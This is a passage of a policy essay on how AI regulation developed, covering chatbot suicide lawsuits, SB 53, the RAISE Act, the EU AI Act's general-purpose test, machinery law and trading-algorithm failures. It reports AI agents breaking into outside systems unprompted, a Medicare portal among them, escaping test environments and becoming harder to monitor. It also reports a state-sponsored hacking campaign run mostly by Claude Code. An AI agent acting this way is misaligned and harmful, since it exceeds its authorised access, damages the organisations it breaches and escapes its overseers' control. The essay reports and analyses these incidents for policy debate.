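Politics then turned against AI regulation, while the models kept improving. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of the law Newsom later signed. Newsom argued that a law limited to the largest models could create false confidence, because smaller specialised systems might be just as dangerous. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025. International meetings shifted their focus from safety to investment and adoption, according to CSIS. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome" national standard (for background, see Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency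 Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

By then chatbots were more fluent than ever and had billions of monthly users, yet political attention fell in Washington. A change of government explains the decline better than fluency or the number of users does. Concern moved to the states and to a different harm.

### Advice and attachment

A chatbot can harm its user without anyone else acting on what it says. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a companion service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026. When Character.AI announced its bankruptcy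 in October 2026, Futurism's coverage still mentioned lawsuits over the deaths of minors.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and introduced parental controls.

How many such deaths chatbots have caused is very hard to say. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to

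0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

Many suicidal users would have been suicidal without the chatbot, and it may have helped some of them. The number of deaths among users therefore doesn't show how many the chatbot caused. The chat records in individual cases are better evidence, because they show what the chatbot told someone in danger.

Legislators responded with rules aimed at conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that have a natural-language interface and can meet a user's social needs. Its scope depends on conversation because the harm it addresses occurs through conversation. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, tell people they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, and remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Injured users can sue. Garcia campaigned for the law, so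 identifiable victims clearly mattered as well as speech.

### Help with weapons

Models might also help someone who already intends to cause harm. On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information that was public on the internet. If he could have found that information as easily with a search engine, ChatGPT made little difference.

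The larger fear is of biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill a great many people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus but used harmless materials.

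Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help).

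The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into capable virologists within a few weeks. So few people finished that it can't rule out a moderate benefit, and it didn't test trained biologists. Models have improved much since then. Laws that mention biological weapons therefore address a predicted harm, while the chatbot laws respond to deaths that have already happened.

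### Agents that run code

A language model produces only text, but it can act on a computer if a developer connects it to a program that treats some of its output as commands. The program runs each command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next command. Whether or not its sentences sound natural, the model can repeat this process enough times to search a network, test passwords and copy files without a human reading each step.

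In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, but humans chose the targets.

The incidents of 2026 were different because nobody had asked the agents to break in. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Nextgov, a US outlet that covers government technology, reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the securities regulator.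 Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents.

Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

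OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-2 because of what people might do with its prose, and little misuse followed. When Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, its concern was what the model could do to computers, an ability testers could measure directly.

### Why Washington changed its mind

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in US policy debate to the announcement of Mythos. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Mythos had partly inspired an earlier version of the order, which Trump abandoned shortly before signing this one (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, and the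 order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

The incidents with agents prompted members of Congress to respond. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Representative Sara Jacobs, who is sponsoring another bill, complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

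The timing supports the reasons politicians gave. Models had been fluent for years, and ChatGPT had been popular since 2023, but in the spring and summer of 2026 new evidence showed that models could break into systems, sometimes when nobody had told them to. Still, politicians don't always give their real reasons, and years of talking to chatbots may have made rogue agents easier for them to imagine.

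### What developers must do now

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first US state law specifically about frontier AI. Under its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model is covered if it was trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many distinct tasks, and if its training, including later modifications, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

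Fluency isn't one of the tests. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of word fragments in the training text. For GPT-3, this gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations,

about a three-hundredth of the threshold. SB 53 would therefore exempt a model whose news articles people could barely tell from human writing. It might cover a robot model, if a company trained a sufficiently general one with enough computing power, because the definition of AI includes systems whose output affects "physical or virtual environments". The one obvious sign that legislators had chatbots in mind is a requirement to publish which languages a model supports.

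Developers of covered models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group.

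Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The deaths of Setzer and Raine fall outside this definition. The Medicare breach probably does too, since its effects were minor. A developer would have to report a similar incident only in certain cases, such as when the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

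Legislators weakened the bill during its passage. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The bill now relies largely on companies assessing themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to collect evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules, but also calls for stronger outside checks.

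New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version adopts California's definitions of a covered model. It is stricter than California's law in places, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. Illinois has a similar framework, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

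Other duties come from general law. Families can sue over defective products, and breaking into a computer is a crime, although prosecutors may struggle to prove intent when an AI agent broke in unprompted. The EU has separate duties for general-purpose models.

These obligations are lighter than those on driverless cars. California can suspend a driverless car company's permit immediately, as it did with Cruise, but nothing in SB 53 allows an official to withdraw a dangerous model. Language models have attracted far more political debate than driverless cars since 2022, yet officials have weaker powers to stop them. The novelty explanation predicts this pattern, which also makes it hard to argue that fluency has attracted excessive regulation.

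### The bills that are not yet law

Congress has produced many proposals but no frontier AI law. By September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock considered it the best federal safety framework proposed by July, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

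That draft treated chatbot speech and catastrophic risk as separate problems. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it would have replaced state rules on frontier developers but left those on companion chatbots in place. Its definition of a critical safety incident also did not require that anyone be harmed, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so it might have covered more near misses than SB 53 does.

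In July, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a narrower bill from the same project. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with two other main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

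| Proposal | Form in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, announced 3 December | Independent organisations | Approval required before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government staff inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended actions |

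The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills and is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let the government limit the growth of capabilities, which could in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go further, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

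For now, the White House prefers agreements with companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, presents its September accord as an alternative to regulation. The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

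### How much does speech explain?

Fluent language and the deaths that parents made public almost entirely explain the rules on companion chatbots. Fluency also explains much of the reaction to GPT-2. It explains less of the alarm in 2023, when ChatGPT's huge audience and GPT-4's range of abilities were also new, and very little of the shift in 2026, which followed evidence of hacking. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define the models they cover by generality and computing power.

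A defender of the fluency claim could answer that language is behind all of this. It helped attract users, and learning from human text gave models their wide range of skills, including programming. That is probably true, but it changes the claim. It would mean that attention follows abilities that language made possible, some of them dangerous, rather than that people mistake eloquence for danger.

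Rogue agents have had only small effects so far, and the biology trial found no significant help for novices. On that record alone, the talk of catastrophe would look excessive. But the agents' break-ins were failures to control systems that are quickly becoming more capable, and waiting for a major disaster would be a poor way to find out how serious those failures are.

The hardest question is how politicians would have treated an equally capable system that couldn't talk, because nobody has built one with the same range. The closest evidence is President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins, which don't hold conversations.

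## The European Union's AI Act: a legal test based on language

The European Union's AI Act provides the best legal evidence for the claim that AI safety attention follows fluent language, because officials consider whether a model can generate language when deciding if some of the Act's rules cover it. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is a trained program, such as GPT-4. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot, a hiring tool or a robot, and it may contain a model that another company made.

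### Rules for models and rules for systems

The rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that puts one on the EU market must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

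Companies have stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced ones. They must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a computation. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also give this status to models trained with less computation.

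The Act's rules for systems depend mainly on what they are used for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, marking exams, border control or deciding who gets public benefits. The Act therefore covers the benefit-scoring software that Amos Toh thought too few people were discussing, even though that software does not hold conversations or control machinery.

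An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside assessment of that product. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, make the system accurate and robust, and monitor it after sale.

The Act divides products into two lists (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). The high-risk duties apply directly to Section A products, such as toys and medical devices. For Section B products, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the EU instead adds AI requirements to the laws that already govern them. Driverless cars have therefore never been directly subject to the Act's high-risk duties. Vehicles already needed official approval before sale in the EU, so this gap is less odd than it seems from their kinetic energy alone.

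One part of the Act does regulate conversation. Since 2 August 2026, providers of new chatbots have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission also expects an AI agent to disclose whom it is acting for. It makes sense for these rules to depend on interaction with people, because they address deception, and a weather model that doesn't interact with people can't deceive them.

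ChatGPT influenced the rules for general-purpose models, but the debate about them began earlier. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no such rules. National governments added some to their negotiating position, which they had spent months drafting and adopted six days after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added its own version in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

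### How the Commission recognises a general-purpose model

The Act's definition requires "significant generality" but gives companies no way to measure it. The European Commission decided that a complete list of tasks wasn't feasible, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two signs that companies can check easily. Under paragraph 17, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate either language (including speech and computer code) or images or video from text.

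The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because it is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The estimate used earlier for GPT-3 shows how much data that would be:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 1 billion) ≈ 17 trillion word fragments.

GPT-3, at about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would exceed the EU threshold but falls far below the one in California's SB 53. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the figure after concluding that its examples below 10²³ were research models from non-commercial groups, which the Act wasn't meant to cover. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

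In paragraph 19, the Commission explained that language matters because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It wrote, "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." (A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, sound or images.) This reasoning is based on what language lets a model do, not on whether the model sounds human or persuades anyone that it has a mind.

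Under paragraph 20, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. An unusually versatile model can be general-purpose without meeting the criterion. The guidelines give six examples of models that meet the criterion but are too narrow, including one that transcribes speech and one that reads text aloud. A voice generator could therefore sound perfectly human and still not count as general-purpose. One would expect the Commission to include such a model if it were mistaking fluency for danger.

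However, the guidelines give no example of a model that counts as general-purpose without generating language or images. They do give six examples of how a model can meet the criterion but still fall outside the rules.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The test doesn't appear to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown gave the same threshold a year later, although it misdated the guidelines to 2026, and legislators didn't change the definition of a general-purpose model when they amended the Act that summer.

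### Four models with the same training compute

The effect of the language criterion is clearest when models are otherwise comparable. Suppose companies train a text model, a weather model and two robot models with 10²⁴ FLOP each, ten times the threshold. The text and weather models are the Commission's examples, and the robot models are hypothetical.

| Model | Generates language? | Does many distinct tasks? | Likely result |
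|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on a broad range of writing | Yes | Yes | General-purpose |
| Weather model | No | No | Not general-purpose |
| Model that outputs only motor commands, for many kinds of robot | No | Arguably | Presumed not general-purpose, but an exception is possible |
| Model that outputs motor commands and text | Yes | Arguably | Presumed general-purpose, unless it is too narrow |

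The text and weather models are easy cases, because the criterion and the underlying definition give the same answer. The robot models are harder. If the model without text could control factory arms, delivery vehicles and humanoids, and could fold laundry, load pallets and cook, its developer could point to paragraph 17 and conclude that the rules don't apply. If the Commission disagreed, it would have to argue that the model is an exception.

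It would have a good argument, because folding laundry and cooking are distinct tasks and the model can go into many different products, which is another part of the Act's definition. The developer could reply that the model has only one task, moving robots, and that the Commission treats a model of "weather patterns or physical systems" as narrow. That reply seems weak, because the Commission's example is a model that can do nothing else. The answer would depend on how finely physical work is divided into tasks, which the guidelines don't explain.

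If the model gains a text output but its physical skills stay the same, the presumption reverses, and the developer has to explain why the model is *not* general-purpose. This makes sense if the model can also answer questions and write code, because it is then more versatile, but much less sense if it only produces short status messages, such as "gripper blocked". The robot can do the same work and cause the same injuries with or without those messages. Officials who examined both models closely should reach the same conclusion about each, but the developer of the model without text output has less reason to request an examination.

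If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is wrongly excluded from the general-purpose category, the consequences are limited. Its developer avoids duties on documentation, copyright and training data, but wouldn't normally have had to run safety tests. The consequences are greater above 10²⁵ FLOP, because the duties for systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. A developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a robot model that generates no language, and argue that it doesn't have to run safety tests or report incidents to the Commission.

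Many robot makers will adapt an existing language model instead of training one from scratch. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Most adaptations would use far less, so the original developer would keep its duties for the language model, while the robot maker would remain responsible for the robot under product law. The original developer may know little about how its model behaves when it controls a robot arm.

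### A threshold for biology

The United States briefly tried a different approach. Officials worried that biological models could help someone design a pathogen, so President Biden's 2023 order set a much lower reporting threshold for them, 10²³ operations, whether or not they could produce language.

Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, shows the difference. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which gives

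6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about 22 times the US threshold for biological models. But President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier. In the EU, Evo 2 probably doesn't meet the language criterion, because it generates DNA sequences, so the Commission would have to treat it as an exception.

The US threshold was crude too. Computing power is a weak indicator of whether a biological model is dangerous, and many harmless models would have crossed the threshold. But the order shows that officials can write a rule for a specific danger. The EU's test for general-purpose models is based on versatility instead, so it is a poor way to find specialised models that could do great harm.

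### Why the EU moved machinery in 2026

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Under Section A, the maker of a robot with high-risk AI would have had to comply with the Act's detailed duties as well as machinery law. The Commission must now add corresponding AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

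Legislators also gave other industries more time. The high-risk duties for AI in products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Those for listed uses, such as hiring and policing, start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

The machinery change was mainly meant to avoid double regulation. A manufacturer might have had to assess the same vision system under two laws, with different paperwork for each. The delays were introduced because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. However, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the machinery change as a late proposal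 that remained contentious for a long time.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged legislators to reject the deal. It argues in *AI Omnibus deal* that machinery law may protect people from physical injury but wasn't designed for the full range of harms from AI. For example, a machine might set a worker's pace or monitor how often the worker stops. EDRi fears that manufacturers will avoid the strictest rules by describing such functions as optimisation or quality control.

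The amended Act partly addresses this objection. AI that manages or monitors workers can still be high-risk because of its use, even when it is built into a machine. The new definition of a safety component excludes functions that only improve convenience or performance, but it still includes any component whose failure would endanger people, even if the manufacturer calls it an optimiser.

EDRi's concern about weaker safeguards is harder to dismiss. The Commission must carry over the Act's requirements on risk management, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reports. That list omits employers' separate duty under the Act to inform workers before using a high-risk system. Legislators promised a consistent level of protection, but nobody can check whether the new requirements provide it until the Commission has written them.

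### What machine makers must do from January 2027

Robots will still be regulated before 2028 despite the move. Most of the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The regulation is binding law, unlike the robot safety standards that manufacturers often use to show that they comply.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that need an outside assessor. One is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and another is machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers may assess a further group of machines themselves only if they fully follow approved standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of an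 EU expert group on machinery.

The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider what a self-evolving machine might do after they sell it. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the agricultural machinery trade association CEMA, lists several of the requirements. The risk assessment must cover where the machine could move and what tasks it could perform. The machine must communicate properly with its operator, and its software must store data each time it makes a safety decision. A mobile robot must stay within a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection.

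Those records could help investigators after an accident, as the Uber car's data did in Tempe. Manufacturers' representatives have asked for more time to meet some requirements, including those for self-evolving control systems. They argue that the standards will arrive too late for companies to prepare, according to the machinery safety consultancy IBF.

The rule about outside assessors may miss some general-purpose robots, because it covers only machine learning that ensures a safety function. If a learned model decides every movement of a humanoid robot while a simple separate circuit operates the emergency stop, the manufacturer could argue that only the circuit ensures safety, so no outside assessor has to examine the model. That arrangement may be good enough for an arm bolted to the floor behind a fence, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. It is also unclear whether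 a model that stops learning before sale counts as "self-evolving".

These gaps arise because machinery law was designed for machines with a known purpose and a separate safety system, and a robot that uses one model for everything may have neither. Whether the robot talks makes little difference to these gaps.

### Enforcement begins with models

The amendment didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher amount is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could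 be fined €900 million.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company might argue that this exclusion covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

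Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details about how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The first major test of the rules for general-purpose models is therefore about break-ins and loss of control, and the seriousness of these problems doesn't depend on how well the agents write.

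Missing standards and pressure to simplify regulation explain the difference in timing better than a preference for regulating systems that use language. Developers of language models can already face large fines under the Act, while manufacturers have until 2028 to meet its AI requirements for machines, which seems to support the neglect claim. But the delay covers only these additional requirements, and machinery law has long applied to robots. Systems that use language have been delayed too. For example, a company that builds a chatbot to interview job applicants gets the extra 16 months to meet its high-risk duties.

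### Language as a sign of generality

The Commission's test is best understood as a shortcut for finding versatile models. This shortcut was reasonable in 2025 because nearly all the most versatile models generated language. Officials also needed a test that a small company could apply without running hundreds of experiments. They acknowledged that training compute was an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, and said they might use benchmarks in future.

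The shortcut's mistakes are harder to catch when it wrongly leaves a model out than when it wrongly includes one. A developer whose narrow speech-generating model is wrongly included has a strong incentive to object and can show how little the model does. But if the shortcut leaves out a versatile robot model, the developer has no reason to object and may never contact the AI Office, so officials could first learn about the model from an accident.

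That risk will grow as companies train larger robot models. The Commission can reduce it by revising its own guidelines, without another amendment to the Act. It could add an example of a robot model that counts as general-purpose even though it doesn't generate language, and explain how many kinds of physical work a model must be able to do to qualify.

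## Trading algorithms and autonomous weapons: systems that act without speaking

For decades, some agentic systems have acted without conversing with anyone. Trading programs buy and sell shares without a human approving each order, and some weapons can pick a target and fire at it. If officials neglect agentic systems because those systems are silent, we would expect few rules for either.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

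On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by almost 1,000 points and regained most of the loss within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their findings.

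The trouble started in the market for E-Minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, while the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using human traders and programs that adjusted for price and time.

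Trading volume was a bad guide to how much selling the market could absorb. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth, volume might double to 100,000 and the program would try to sell 9,000, although no new buyers had arrived.

| Time (pm) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
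| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency trading firms sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
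| 2:51 | The program finishes selling while prices are rising |

A separate crisis then followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Their staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and a significant number of firms stopped trading altogether. With few buyers left, some orders matched "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms post only because they have to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below earlier levels.

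The exchange's pause helped one market because it stopped all trading at once and gave buyers time to return. In the other market, firms paused individually, which did damage because it removed buyers while sell orders kept coming.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term investors as a group were selling 30,000 more than they were buying, so the program was big enough to account for the whole difference. This doesn't prove that it was the only cause of the fall. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's own trading records, finds that the 16 high-frequency firms did not cause the fall. CME Group, which runs the E-Mini market, maintained that its market kept absorbing orders in an orderly way, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the regulators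 found that offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

In 2015, US prosecutors identified another possible contributor to the crash when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

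### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing software cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the mistake back nine years.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter had stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

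In July 2012 Knight's engineers wrote new code for SMARS and reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work. When trading opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. It had no working counter, so it kept sending orders.

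SMARS bought and sold more than 397 million shares. Knight's staff could see a huge position building up but couldn't tell where it came from. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The loss came to

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened that morning, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

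Power Peg was dangerous because it could act thousands of times a second, had access to a lot of money, and had lost its instruction to stop. It didn't learn or predict anything, and few people today would call it AI, but a far more sophisticated agent could fail in the same way.

### The controls on automated trading

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent what happened at Knight. It proposed the market access rule in January 2010, four months before the crash, and adopted it that November. Brokers must have controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is clearly wrong, or if it seems to be a duplicate. They must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

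Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop an order. Its main risk monitor depended on an employee watching a screen and remembering the limits. Its chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" for complying, but not that it complied.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). Courthouse News reported that this was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so other brokers probably learned more from the loss than from the fine. The loss had pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, and a competitor merged with it the following year.

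Changes to trading pauses were a more direct response to the 2010 crash. Within about five weeks, the SEC approved a trial that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. A more precise system began replacing it in 2013. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, nobody can normally trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at one of those limits for 15 seconds, trading pauses. The exchanges also banned stub quotes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

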